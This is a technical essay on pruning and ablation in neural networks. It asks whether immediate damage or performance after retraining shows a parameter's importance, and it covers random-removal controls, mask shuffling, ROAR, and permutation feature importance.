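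Muralidharan and colleagues then compared 15 candidate shapes for an 8-billion-parameter model, which differed in number of layers, number of heads and layer widths. The ranking changed a good deal during the first 300 or so steps of retraining and then settled. They recommend briefly retraining every candidate before choosing one to train further. However, the comparison lasted only 400 steps, or 1.8 billion tokens, so they saw the ranking hold steady for only about 100 steps. The finished model trained on 94 billion tokens, roughly fifty times as many, and they did not train all 15 candidates that far to check whether the ranking held.

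### Comparisons with little variation

A weak correlation can mean that two quantities are barely related, or that the experimenter compared cases that were too similar, a problem statisticians call range restriction. For example, height predicts success in basketball much less well among professionals than in the general population, because nearly all professionals are tall.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each extra unit of immediate damage adds b to the final loss, that immediate damage varies across the pruned networks with standard deviation σ, and that everything else, including luck during retraining, scatters the final loss with standard deviation s. If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, then

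r = bσ / √(b²σ² + s²) and τ = (2/π) arcsin r,

where r is the ordinary linear correlation. Let b and s both be 0.02. If σ is 1, τ is 0.5. If σ is 0.1, τ is 0.06. The effect of damage on the final loss is the same in both cases, but the second experiment would seem to show that there is none.

Random pruning of large networks restricts the range in this way. If a network has n filters, and the damages from removing them one by one have mean μ and standard deviation μ and simply add up, then the total damage from removing a random half has a mean of nμ/2 and a standard deviation of about μ√n/2. The standard deviation is therefore about 1/√n of the mean, which is roughly a third for a layer of ten filters and 1.5% for the 4,224 feature maps of the VGG-16 bird classifier. Real damage doesn't add up exactly, but a random half of thousands of filters will still nearly always contain about half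 of the important ones. The experiments with wider versions of LeNet5-Mini are ambiguous for this reason, since widening a layer makes recovery harder to predict but also makes random halves more alike.

A random sample will also miss the sets that oracle pruning is meant to find. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose half the filters in a 64-filter layer, and the best of a thousand random choices is unlikely to be close to the best overall. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they sampled to measure a correlation, not to find the true oracle. Their results on large networks therefore give little evidence about how a set with exceptionally low damage would perform after retraining.

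The final performances also fall within a restricted range. Removing half the filters from each layer leaves a network of the same shape whichever filters are removed, so with unlimited ideal retraining, every pruned version would perform equally well and there would be no final order to predict. The image networks trained for only 30 to 120 epochs after pruning, but that was enough to bring the versions closer together in performance.

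But range restriction can't fully explain the weak correlations. Laurent and colleagues compared networks with very different amounts of immediate damage, including some whose pruning they had optimized to keep it low, and the correlation on the CIFAR-10 networks was still weak. The final results varied little because nearly every version recovered almost completely. For LeNet5-Mini, Feng and colleagues tested all 45 possible sets of filters at both 20% sparsity (two of ten removed) and 80% sparsity (eight of ten removed), so sampling did not cause the loss of correlation between those levels. The final differences were not pure luck either, since a 10% retraining predicted them.

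### Wider comparisons

Immediate damage predicts performance after retraining better when the pruned networks differ more. The eight half-sized Llama models of Xu and colleagues had perplexities between 11.9 and 36,761.5 before retraining. Of their 28 pairs, 21 were in the same order after retraining on 50 billion tokens, which gives a τ of 0.5. Chance alone would produce agreement at least this good 5.4% of the time, so eight models are not quite enough to rule it out. The comparison also mixes methods that remove single weights with methods that remove whole layers, and the type of removal may affect perplexity both before and after retraining. The most damaged model, whose initial perplexity was about a hundred times the next highest, still ended with a lower perplexity than two others, which is why Xu and colleagues call initial perplexity on its own a poor predictor.

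Comparing different levels of sparsity widens the range further, since pruning more usually does more damage both before and after retraining. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) compares sparsity levels in language models specialized in maths and code. Versions that lost more performance at first generally also performed worse after fine-tuning. The exceptions included a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, which did better after fine-tuning with 10% or 15% pruned than with 5% pruned.

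In the Minitron experiments, Muralidharan and colleagues removed embedding channels in one, two or four rounds, re-scoring the channels each time. The three models had losses of 5.43, 5.55 and 5.24 before retraining, and all reached 1.92 after it. In another test, they pruned to a single target shape using two ways of averaging the importance scores, which gave starting losses of 7.18 and 8.73. The model that started at 7.18 kept the lower loss throughout 400 steps of retraining. Starting loss therefore predicted the result when the models differed by 1.55 but not when they differed by about 0.3, though two tests are too few to show how large the difference must be.

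### What follows from a weak correlation

Among networks of the same size with similar immediate damage, that damage is a poor predictor of which will perform best after full retraining, contrary to a common assumption. A short retraining predicts this much better. Laurent and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both conclude that a pruning criterion should take retraining into account if the network will be retrained. Immediate damage may still help to rule out very bad choices. Feng and colleagues also exempt methods used without retraining, such as SparseGPT, where criteria based on the rise in loss do beat magnitude.

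Despite the weak correlations, D₀ still measures importance in the other sense, which is how much the original network relied on the removed parameters. How well the pruned network performs after retraining doesn't change this.

These studies also don't show how immediate damage compares with damage after retraining for single parameters. Nearly all of them remove large sets, which mixes the effects of important and unimportant parameters. The closest case is LeNet5-Mini with two of ten filters removed from one layer, where the two measurements agreed well. To test single units, an experimenter could remove each of the 20 units in the first hidden layer of the digit network separately and retrain each resulting network several times with different random seeds. The repeated runs would show how much of the units' ranking after retraining was due to chance.

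## Why a pruning curve with retraining can validate an uninformative score

If immediate damage is a poor guide to performance after retraining, then performance after retraining is a poor guide to immediate damage. Researchers have often relied on it anyway. In *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018), Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that papers on filter pruning credit a network's recovery after fine-tuning to the soundness of the score that chose the filters. The reasoning goes like this:

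1. An importance score gave these parameters the lowest values.
2. An experimenter removed them and retrained the rest.
3. The network then performed about as well as before.
4. So the removed parameters did little in the original network, and the score is a good one.

The first three steps are observations, but the fourth also depends on the assumption that the network would not have recovered if the experimenter had removed a different set of the same size.

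Suppose an experimenter assigns random scores to the 20 units in the first hidden layer of the digit network, removes the five lowest-scoring units, and retrains. Accuracy may well return to 94%. All three observations would then hold for a score that contains no information about the network.

Recovery is weaker evidence for a score the more often random sets also recover. If random sets recover 19 times out of 20, recovery is at most 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 times as likely under a good score as under a worthless one, so it should raise someone's confidence in the score from 50% to at most about 51%. If random sets recover only once in 20 tries, the same result could raise that confidence to 95%.

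In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues call sparsity levels "trivial" when a network can reach full accuracy even after random pruning. For two of their image networks, this range extended to 20% sparsity. A curve that stays flat over that range is therefore not evidence that the score used for pruning is informative.

### Random removal as a control

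Mittal and colleagues tested the missing premise on VGG-16, which classified about 69% of ImageNet images correctly before pruning. They worked backwards from the last convolutional layer, removing the same share of filters from each layer and fine-tuning for one epoch before moving to the next. They then fine-tuned the whole network for 12 epochs on a tenth of the training images.

They compared random removal with six scores. Three use a filter's output: its average size, how often it is zero, and its entropy, which measures how much the output varies between images. A fourth multiplies entropy by average output. The other two are the total size of the filter's weights and the size of its gradient. The table gives percentage accuracy after fine-tuning. The last column comes from a separate run that used all the training images.

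| Score | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 50% removed, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.0 | 56.9 | 41.5 | 67.0 |
| Average output | 65.2 | 57.0 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| Entropy | 64.1 | 54.9 | 40.5 | 66.4 |
| Entropy × average output | 63.7 | 55.0 | 40.1 | 66.3 |
| Total weight size | 66.7 | 59.3 | 43.6 | 67.6 |
| Share of zeros | 64.7 | 56.4 | 42.2 | 67.1 |
| Gradient size | 63.6 | 54.3 | 37.9 | 66.6 |

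Random removal beat four of the six scores in every column. Only total weight size consistently beat random removal, and at 50% its lead fell from 2.4 points to 0.6 when fine-tuning used all the images. A paper that reported only the entropy result could truthfully say that its method removed half the filters with a loss of less than three points. Without the random-removal result in the top row, that would look like evidence that entropy measures importance.

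On ResNet-50, Mittal and colleagues compared random removal only with removal by total weight size. Random removal did better in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 0.8 points, but they don't report how much results vary between runs, so this is best treated as a tie.

A score designed for a specific task did no better than random removal. To prune a VGG-16 that had to recognise only 52 of the 1,000 categories, they scored filters using gradients computed on images from those categories alone. After fine-tuning, accuracy at the three levels of pruning was 85.7%, 79.5% and 65.5% with this score, compared with 85.9%, 82.0% and 69.2% with random removal.

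Mittal and colleagues also measured accuracy after pruning each layer, before fine-tuning. Random removal did no more damage than removal by score, except in the first four layers, where removal by weight size did less. The scores may therefore have carried little information about immediate damage either. But this is weak evidence about the original network, because they fine-tuned after pruning each layer, so only the first layer they pruned was tested in the original network.

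A longer version of the study, *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018), shows that the pruned network recovers mainly by changing its convolutional layers. Accuracy reached 8% when only the fully connected layers at the end could change, 66.2% when only the convolutional layers could, and 67% when all layers could. The recovered network therefore uses altered filters to recognise images, so its accuracy is poor evidence about what the original filters did.

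Mittal and colleagues also trained a half-sized VGG-16 from random starting values, which reached 61.9%. Inheriting filters added about five points, but randomly chosen filters added nearly as much as filters chosen by weight size. So when a pruned network beats one trained from scratch, this shows that the surviving parameters are useful, but not that the score was a good way to choose them.

Comparisons of pruned language models can lack a random-removal control. Xu and colleagues tested six methods without one. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, their half-sized models averaged between 64.4% and 68.1% on eight tests, but we can't tell how many of the methods beat random removal.

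### A good score can look useless

Retraining can also hide real differences between scores. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), Wagner, Roux and colleagues removed two of every four neighbouring weights from language models of several sizes. They chose the weights by magnitude, by SparseGPT, or by Wanda, which multiplies a weight's magnitude by the typical size of its input.

They then adjusted the surviving weights one transformer block at a time. (A block consists of an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it.) They recorded the original block's outputs on sample text and trained the pruned block to reproduce them:

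minimize over W′ the average of ‖B(x; W) − B(x′; M ⊙ W′)‖²,

where B is the block's function, W holds its original weights and M is the mask. The input x comes from the original model, while x′ comes from the blocks they have already pruned and adjusted. The pruned block therefore learns to compensate for errors made earlier in the model. This "local reconstruction" is a form of retraining with a small budget. It used 256 pieces of text, at most about a million tokens in all, and no correct answers, only the original model's own internal values.

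The table shows average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks, in per cent.

| Model | Magnitude, before | Wanda, before | SparseGPT, before | Magnitude, after | Wanda, after | SparseGPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 33.3 | 36.8 | 38.5 | 39.3 | 43.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 32.3 | 48.3 | 52.9 | 51.3 | 55.3 | 55.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41.2 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.6 |
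| Qwen-2.5-72B | 51.1 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 69.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 47.5 | 48.6 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 52.4 | 53.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 49.9 | 53.7 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 58.9 | 62.9 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 63.7 |

For Qwen-2.5-7B, an 18-point gap between magnitude and Wanda disappeared after reconstruction. These two methods give the cleanest comparison, because SparseGPT's "before" figures already include some recovery. Magnitude and Wanda remove the same number of weights from every group of four and leave the rest unchanged, so the gap before reconstruction must come from which weights they removed. It shows that Wanda is much better at identifying the weights the original model relied on. Magnitude does badly because a few inputs in these models are far larger than the others, and a small weight on a very large input can matter a great deal.

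An experimenter who measured accuracy only after reconstruction would see 61.5% for both and might wrongly conclude that including the input size in the score had achieved nothing, which is the reverse of the usual mistake. Wagner and colleagues suggest that sophisticated scores seem better partly because they make up for the lack of adaptation after pruning. This is a reason not to bother with Wanda when compressing a model, but the 18-point difference is still real for someone studying the original model.

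With unlimited ideal retraining, even a perfect measure of immediate damage would be no better than random choice for deciding which of the 20 units in the digit network's first hidden layer to prune.

Magnitude still trailed after reconstruction in several models. It was about four points behind in the two smallest Qwen models, and it was also behind in two Llama models that are not especially small. In LLaMA-2-7B, the gap between magnitude and SparseGPT narrowed only from 4.10 points to 3.95. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the gaps disappear as models grow, and the largest models in both families fit that. But LLaMA-2-13B had a gap of 4.4 points after reconstruction while the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B had almost none, so size can't be the whole explanation. Even in Qwen-2.5-7B, a small difference remained in perplexity, which was 10.2 after magnitude pruning and reconstruction, compared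 with 9.6 for Wanda.

Salim and colleagues likewise found that the choice of what to prune can still affect results after a short recovery. In their Llama models, computing the importance scores on maths problems, or on a mixture that included them, gave the best results, even though general instruction text worked best for the recovery stage. They trained on only about 1.5 million tokens from each dataset, and a longer recovery might have weakened the effect.

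### Beating random removal without ranking the weights

A score that beats random removal after retraining must contain some information, but that information may have nothing to do with individual parameters.

The digit network has 15,680 weights in its first layer, 200 in its second and 100 in its last. If an experimenter removes 90% of them at random, each output unit has a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of losing all ten of its incoming weights. On average, three or four of the ten output units end up with no input and produce the same value for every image. Retraining can't change that while the removed weights stay at zero.

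Another score could instead give every weight in the first layer a random number between 0 and 1, and every other weight a random number between 1 and 2. Pruning the lowest-scoring 90% then removes 14,382 weights, all from the first layer. Each of that layer's units keeps about 65 of its 784 inputs, and the later layers stay intact. After retraining, this network would almost certainly perform better than the one with the disconnected outputs, even though the score ranks the weights within each layer at random.

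Frankle and colleagues tested for this by randomly shuffling a score's pruning mask within each layer. The shuffle changed which weights were removed but not how many each layer lost. If accuracy after training stays the same, the score's only useful contribution was the share of weights it removed from each layer.

Frankle and colleagues tested four methods of pruning image networks before any training: magnitude, SNIP (gradient times value), GraSP and SynFlow. Shuffling the masks never reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it. Drawing new random starting values for the surviving weights didn't reduce accuracy either. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring weights instead of the lowest, accuracy fell for three of the methods, but GraSP did just as well.

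Magnitude pruning succeeds before training because of how much it removes from each layer. The weights are still random, so their sizes can't reflect anything learned. But the usual initialization draws smaller weights in some layers than in others, and magnitude pruning removes more from those layers. When Frankle and colleagues initialized every layer's weights with the same spread, magnitude pruning lost this advantage and removed the same fraction of every layer, as random pruning does.

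Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, went further and computed the scores from corrupted data, with the pixels of each image scrambled and the labels assigned at random. They tested SNIP, GraSP and a "lottery ticket" method, which trains a network, prunes it by magnitude, and resets the remaining weights to their initial values. The masks from corrupted data were as good as those computed from real images.

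They then pruned without scores. In a ResNet with L layers, they kept a share of the weights in layer l roughly proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), which falls with depth, and chose those weights at random. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a ResNet32 with 98% of its weights removed this way reached 43.9% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for GraSP and 32.1% for SNIP. At 90% sparsity, the three methods were within two points of each other.

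The allocation does not always matter so much. When Mittal and colleagues removed half of VGG-16's filters at random, accuracy after fine-tuning was 67.6% when they took more from the larger layers and 67.0% when they took equal shares from each layer.

### Shuffling masks after training

These tests don't carry over directly to trained networks. An untrained network can't do the task, so none of its weights can be important to doing it. In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (2021), Singh and Liu found that shuffling and redrawing hardly changed the distribution of the surviving weights in each layer, as you would expect when all the weights in a layer are random draws from the same distribution. After training, the weights have specialised, and swapping one for another could matter.

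Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the shuffling after training, and retrained each pruned network on the full original schedule. A ResNet-20 pruned by magnitude returned to full accuracy at sparsities up to 73.8%. With the same masks shuffled within layers, it did so only up to 49%. So magnitude carried information about individual weights, and the curve above 49% sparsity reflects this. Below 49%, though, choosing weights at random worked just as well if each layer kept the same share of its weights, so that part of the curve is no evidence that magnitude picked the right ones.

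The results for gradient times value were more mixed. Shuffling made a clear difference on ResNet-18, a slight one on ResNet-20, and almost none on VGG-16. The VGG-16 result might mean that the score carried no information about single weights, or that the score was good but retraining hid its advantage over the shuffled version. The second explanation is plausible because Molchanov and colleagues found that a squared version of this score, applied to whole filters, agreed almost perfectly with measured damage in a related VGG network. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the original and shuffled masks before retraining.

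Su and colleagues pruned trained networks by magnitude, then shuffled the surviving weights' values within each layer without changing the mask. Shuffling lowered the accuracy reached after retraining on CIFAR-10 from 94.1% to 92.4% for a ResNet32 at 90% sparsity, and from 94.1% to 93.5% for a VGG19. The inherited values were therefore useful, but as with training from scratch, this doesn't establish that the score was a good way to choose among them.

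If retraining is long enough, a network pruned at random after training may end up with no benefit from what it had learned. Frankle and colleagues pruned image networks at random at many points during training and then ran the whole training schedule again. The final accuracy was the same no matter when they pruned, so the trained values of the remaining weights gave no lasting advantage.

### Selecting for trainability

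A score can even pass the shuffling test without measuring what the original network relied on. The test shows that the choice of individual weights affected performance after retraining, but that may be only because the chosen weights left a network that was easier to train.

*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a method that prunes at or near the start of training. Its masks clearly outperform their shuffled versions on ResNet-20, especially at high sparsity, which is a counterexample to the pattern that Frankle and colleagues found. But when the method prunes an untrained network, its advantage has to come from how the remaining weights will train, because the network doesn't yet use any of its weights for the task.

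Pruning masks can also make a network harder to train. SynFlow tends to remove all of a unit's weights. It removed 69% of ResNet-18's units at the highest sparsity where magnitude pruning after training still matched the full network's accuracy. Shuffling the mask cut this to 3.5%, and at higher sparsities the network with the shuffled mask was more accurate. In trained networks, badly scaled surviving weights can slow retraining, as they did in Wang and colleagues' toy digit classifier, so a score that happened to leave well-scaled layers could outperform others for that reason alone.

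Finally, a score may correctly predict damage after retraining but misrank the parameters' importance in the original network. In the three-parameter example, a score that ranks a below c would do better on a curve with retraining, even though that order is wrong for the trained model.

### Matching the random sets

A random control should resemble the chosen set in every respect except the one being tested. Matched random removal takes exactly as many parameters from each layer as score-based removal does. Laurent and colleagues' random baseline did not match these per-layer counts.

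*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses a stricter control in a study of language models. The targeted ablation sets 1,000 weights to zero. For the control, the researchers sorted the weights of each matrix into ten groups by magnitude and drew as many untargeted weights from each group as the targeted set contained. A difference between the two ablations therefore can't come from the number of weights, their distribution among the matrices, or a general tendency to pick large ones. This matching would be a mistake in a test of magnitude itself, since it removes most of the difference in magnitude between the two sets.

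One random set is rarely enough, because results vary by chance from one random set to another. A set chosen by a worthless score has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 matched random sets, so a score that does this just meets the usual 5% standard. Each of the 20 networks needs its own retraining run, which is presumably one reason the control is less common than it should be.

The timing of the comparison also matters. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* reports that language models for maths and code contain neurons specific to those tasks. The study scores each feed-forward neuron by how much more active it is on maths or code than on ordinary questions and conversation, then removes the lowest-scoring 5% to 35%. In every model and at every level of pruning, this did less harm than random removal, which was tested with two random draws. The study made this comparison before any fine-tuning,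 so it does give evidence about what the original models relied on.

They also tried removing the highest-scoring neurons. Performance on the target task collapsed by the time sparsity reached about 10%, while answers to ordinary questions and conversation stayed fairly close to the original model's. This is good evidence that the score finds neurons the task depends on, because general damage to the model would have affected the ordinary answers and conversation too.

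The fine-tuning results add no evidence for task-specific neurons, because the study reports them only for models pruned by the score. After losing 35% of its neurons, the 7-billion-parameter maths model scored 57.9%, and fine-tuning raised this to 73.8%, compared with 94.5% for the intact model. The randomly pruned models started lower, but they might have caught up after fine-tuning, as Mittal and colleagues' image networks did.

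### Compression and high sparsity

Accuracy after retraining is the right measure for people who prune only to get a small, accurate network and don't care how the original worked. The success of random removal helps them, because they can skip a score that takes a lot of compute when a method that takes less gives the same result. But a curve for one method shows only that the whole procedure works. To find out whether the score contributed anything, they still have to plot random removal beside it.

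The problem goes away at high sparsity, where randomly pruned networks stop recovering. In experiments by Frankle and colleagues, VGG-16 returned to full accuracy with 93.1% of its weights removed by magnitude pruning after training, and ResNet-18 with 96.5% removed. With random pruning before training, both networks reached full accuracy only up to 20% sparsity. Where random pruning fails but a good score still allows recovery, the curve can distinguish that score from random selection. At extreme sparsity it no longer can, because no method recovers.

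In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, the pruning methods' scores also diverged as more filters were removed. In the test with 52 categories, removing a quarter of the filters left all the methods within two points of one another after fine-tuning. With three quarters removed, choosing by weight size gave 72.9%, random removal 69.2% and gradient size 63.4%. Every method removed the same number of filters from each layer, so the choice of filters did affect the result. But a low score after retraining doesn't show that gradient size was a poor measure of which filters mattered in the original network, since pruning by it may have kept filters that the network relied on heavily but that retraining could easily have replaced.

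## The case for retraining before measuring

Some researchers argue that a model should be retrained after an ablation before anyone measures the damage. Removing part of a network can produce internal activations that did not occur in training, and some of the rise in loss may come from this mismatch rather than from the absence of what the removed part supplied. Immediate damage can therefore be misleading, although a pruning curve with retraining can also give the wrong idea of how the original network worked.

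### The mismatch argument

The argument starts from the fact that, during training, each layer of a network adjusts to the signals that earlier layers produce. However, dropout, a training method that switches off random units at every step, also trains a network to work, to some extent, with parts missing.

Ablation changes the signals that later layers receive, often to combinations that never occurred in training. Some of these combinations differ more from the training signals than others. A ReLU unit outputs zero on many ordinary inputs, so zeroing it gives later layers a value they also received from it in training, though not always alongside the same other signals. Zeroing a unit that always outputs 3 gives them a value they never received from that unit.

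A network's response to signals it never encountered in training is partly accidental, because training doesn't control it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) raises a similar concern that explanations relying on unfamiliar inputs can depend on the random seed of the training run. If an ablation produces unfamiliar signals and later layers respond badly to them, the loss rises even when the removed part carried nothing the network needed. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, zeroing four massive activations ruined the model's predictions, while replacing them with their averages did no harm.

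The argument is a good objection to reading immediate damage, D₀, as a measure of how much information a part supplied. But its conclusion that immediate damage overstates the part's role doesn't hold as a general rule, because duplicates and self-repair make immediate damage too small, and we don't usually know which error is larger for any one part. The argument also doesn't affect the use of immediate damage to predict what happens when someone removes the part.

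Retraining lets the surviving parameters adapt to the new signals, so it should remove the damage caused by mismatch. But the remaining damage measures the ablated part's role only if retraining removes no other damage, which is much harder to defend.

### Remove and retrain

The best-known version of the argument concerns a network's inputs, not its parameters. Many methods score the pixels of an image by how much they mattered to a classifier's decision. Researchers used to check these scores by blanking out the highest-scoring pixels and seeing how far accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the classifier had never trained on images with blanked-out pixels, so its accuracy might fall whichever pixels were missing. Their alternative is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

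1. Train a classifier, then score every pixel of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from random starting values on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

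Accuracy should fall further when the scores are better. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods on three photo datasets. They compared these with two controls that don't depend on the classifier, removing pixels at random and removing pixels on edges.

The original ImageNet classifier was 76.68% accurate on intact images. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, it scored 0.5%, while new classifiers trained on such images averaged 63.53%. A random tenth of the pixels is therefore enough to achieve most of the original accuracy. The original classifier's accuracy immediately fell by about 76 percentage points, and about 63 of those were lost because it could not use the information in the remaining pixels.

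Three popular scoring methods did worse than the random control. New classifiers trained without the pixels these methods ranked highest were more accurate than those trained without randomly chosen pixels, on all three photo collections and at every level of removal. The same methods seemed to work when Hooker and colleagues skipped the retraining. Two other methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine scores from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random.

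They also ran the reverse test, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and replacing the rest. This is closer to a pruning curve, which keeps the highest-scoring parameters. The scoring methods gave very similar accuracies in this test, so it was much less useful for telling good scores from bad ones.

One experiment used an artificial dataset to show that retraining was necessary. The dataset had 16 inputs, only four of which carried any information about the label. The other 12 were deliberately ranked as most important, the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these useless inputs were removed, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 had been removed.

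But the original model did use those 12 inputs. All 16 inputs shared a noise signal about ten times as strong as the signal that determined the label. The model, a least-squares fit, used the 12 uninformative inputs to estimate this noise and subtract it from the four informative ones. Removing the 12 inputs spoiled the subtraction, but a retrained model could cancel the noise using only the remaining four. So the immediate damage correctly showed that the fitted model relied on the 12 inputs, even though ROAR was also correct that the label could be predicted without them.

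### Information in the masks

Retraining introduces a source of error, because the new classifier can learn from the pattern of missing pixels. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good scoring method marks the object, and the experimenter blanks it out. The new classifier can still find the answer from the position of the blank patch. Accuracy therefore stays high, which gives the good method a bad ROAR score.

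Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this happens with real photos. They trained a classifier only on the masks, black-and-white maps of the pixels a scoring method had selected in CIFAR-10 images. With one method's masks, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full images. The poor results of the popular methods in ROAR may therefore partly reflect such leaks.

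They proposed filling each gap with a weighted average of the surrounding pixels plus a little noise, which makes the gaps much harder to detect. They then ranked eight scoring methods with and without retraining and compared the rankings:

| Order of removal | Spearman's ρ with a fixed colour | Spearman's ρ with blended pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring pixels first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Lowest-scoring pixels first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

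Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is unnecessary with blended pixels, which cuts the computation by about 99%. Measurements with and without retraining agree once the altered images look more natural. This supports the mismatch argument's explanation of the problem but weakens the case for retraining as the solution. Blending also changes what the test measures, because it restores any information about the missing pixel that its neighbours contain. A pixel therefore counts as important only if its surroundings can't replace it.

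The shape of the removed region also affects accuracy after retraining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on photos of 200 bird species. New classifiers were 62% accurate when 90% of the pixels, scattered at random, were replaced, but only 5% accurate when the replaced pixels formed a single random rectangle of the same area. By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a far better explanation of the original classifier, even though neither removal used any information about that classifier.

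They then blurred the maps that real scoring methods had produced. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the classifier. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on the test with blended pixels in 78 of 81. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, so some of that success may have come from removing solid regions. A fairer control would use matched random removal, but with random regions of similar shape.

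### Refitting after shuffling a feature

Statisticians have had a similar argument about tabular data. A common way to measure a feature's importance is to shuffle its column and see how much a trained model's error rises. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues against this when features are correlated. (This is Giles Hooker, not Sara Hooker, who led the ROAR paper.) If a table records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men, and the model has to make predictions for them.

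They simulated data with ten features and gave the first two a correlation of 0.9. Both had a true coefficient of 1, as did three uncorrelated features. In random forests and neural networks, shuffling made the correlated pair look more important than the other three, and often more important than a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. In linear regression, shuffling gave the right order.

Hooker and Mentch attribute the error to extrapolation. In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended only on x₁, and x₂ was positively correlated with x₁. A random forest learned this correctly where it had data. But it had almost no examples with high x₁ and low x₂, and in that region its predictions depended on both variables. Shuffling x₂ moved many rows into that region, which made x₂ look important.

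They recommend alternatives such as training a new model with the feature removed or shuffled. In their simulations, these methods agreed on the order of the features but ranked the correlated pair lower as the correlation grew, because either feature in the pair could replace the other.

This second effect is separate from correcting mismatch. In the earlier equation for people's height in shoes, refitting undid about 90% of the damage from dropping left-leg length, even though a linear equation has no unreliable regions, because a centimetre of leg has the same effect on its prediction whatever the other measurements are. The damage shrank because the refitted equation used right-leg length instead. Refitting therefore corrects an exaggeration in flexible models, but it also hides real reliance on a feature that has a substitute.

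Both effects may be at work in Hooker and Mentch's example of hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature looked important when they shuffled its values in the trained forest, but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. The result doesn't show how much the original forest used temperature. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing correlated features in pairs and retraining each time, which can at least reveal that two features are substitutes.

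A different approach is to keep the shuffled rows closer to realistic data. Hooker and Mentch also replaced values with others that were plausible given the remaining features, and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) restricts the shuffling. In its tests, the restricted versions were much better at identifying the variables that generated the data. But plausible replacements still lower the importance of correlated features, even without retraining, because a value for one leg that is plausible given the other is close to the true one.

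### The retrained model is a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model they test isn't the one the scores were meant to explain. They argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. Song and colleagues' rectangles show how weak this inference can be, since removing a large block of any photo destroys information whether or not the original classifier used it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) adds that retraining gives the new model access to the correct labels again.

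Whether it matters that the model has changed depends on what the experimenter wants to know. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make this case about Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. One version breaks the links between a feature and the others. The other fills in missing features with values inferred from the known ones, so correlated features share credit. Neither involves retraining, but choosing between them is similar to choosing whether to retrain.

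In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan, and supposed that applicants could change the features an explanation ranked highest. Predicted risk fell much faster when applicants followed the version of the explanation that breaks the links between correlated features. The other version sometimes pointed to features that were only correlated with those in the model's formula, so changing them had no effect. A rejected applicant needs an explanation that is true to the model, because the model made the decision.

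In their other example, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The version that shares credit found more of the 40. A biologist looking for those genes doesn't care which of several correlated genes a particular model uses, so the explanation should be true to the data. But such an explanation can credit a feature the model never uses. When they explained a model of death risk that had no access to body mass index, the credit-sharing version still gave the index some importance because it correlated with features such as waist size.

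Immediate damage is true to the model in this sense, while damage after retraining becomes more true to the data as the training budget grows.

### From pixels to parameters

Ablating a unit creates much the same mismatch as blanking out part of an image, because the next layer receives unfamiliar signals, just as a classifier does when given the altered image. Redundancy causes a similar problem in both cases, since a retrained model can do without a pixel or unit that the original relied on if something else can replace it.

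The case for retraining is weaker for parameters than for pixels. Replacing pixels removes information from the image, and retraining can't restore it. If the new classifier trains well and doesn't learn from the mask, its accuracy reflects how much information the remaining pixels contain about the label. Ablating a hidden unit leaves the image intact, so another unit can learn to compute what the missing one did. Being true to the data is a sensible goal for pixels and genes, but the data can't distinguish between interchangeable units.

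ROAR also trains every new classifier from random initial weights, so in this respect it resembles training a pruned network from scratch. A pruned network that keeps its surviving weights and trains only briefly still reflects much of what the original learned. It is therefore better evidence about the original than a network trained from scratch, though less direct than the damage measured immediately after ablation.

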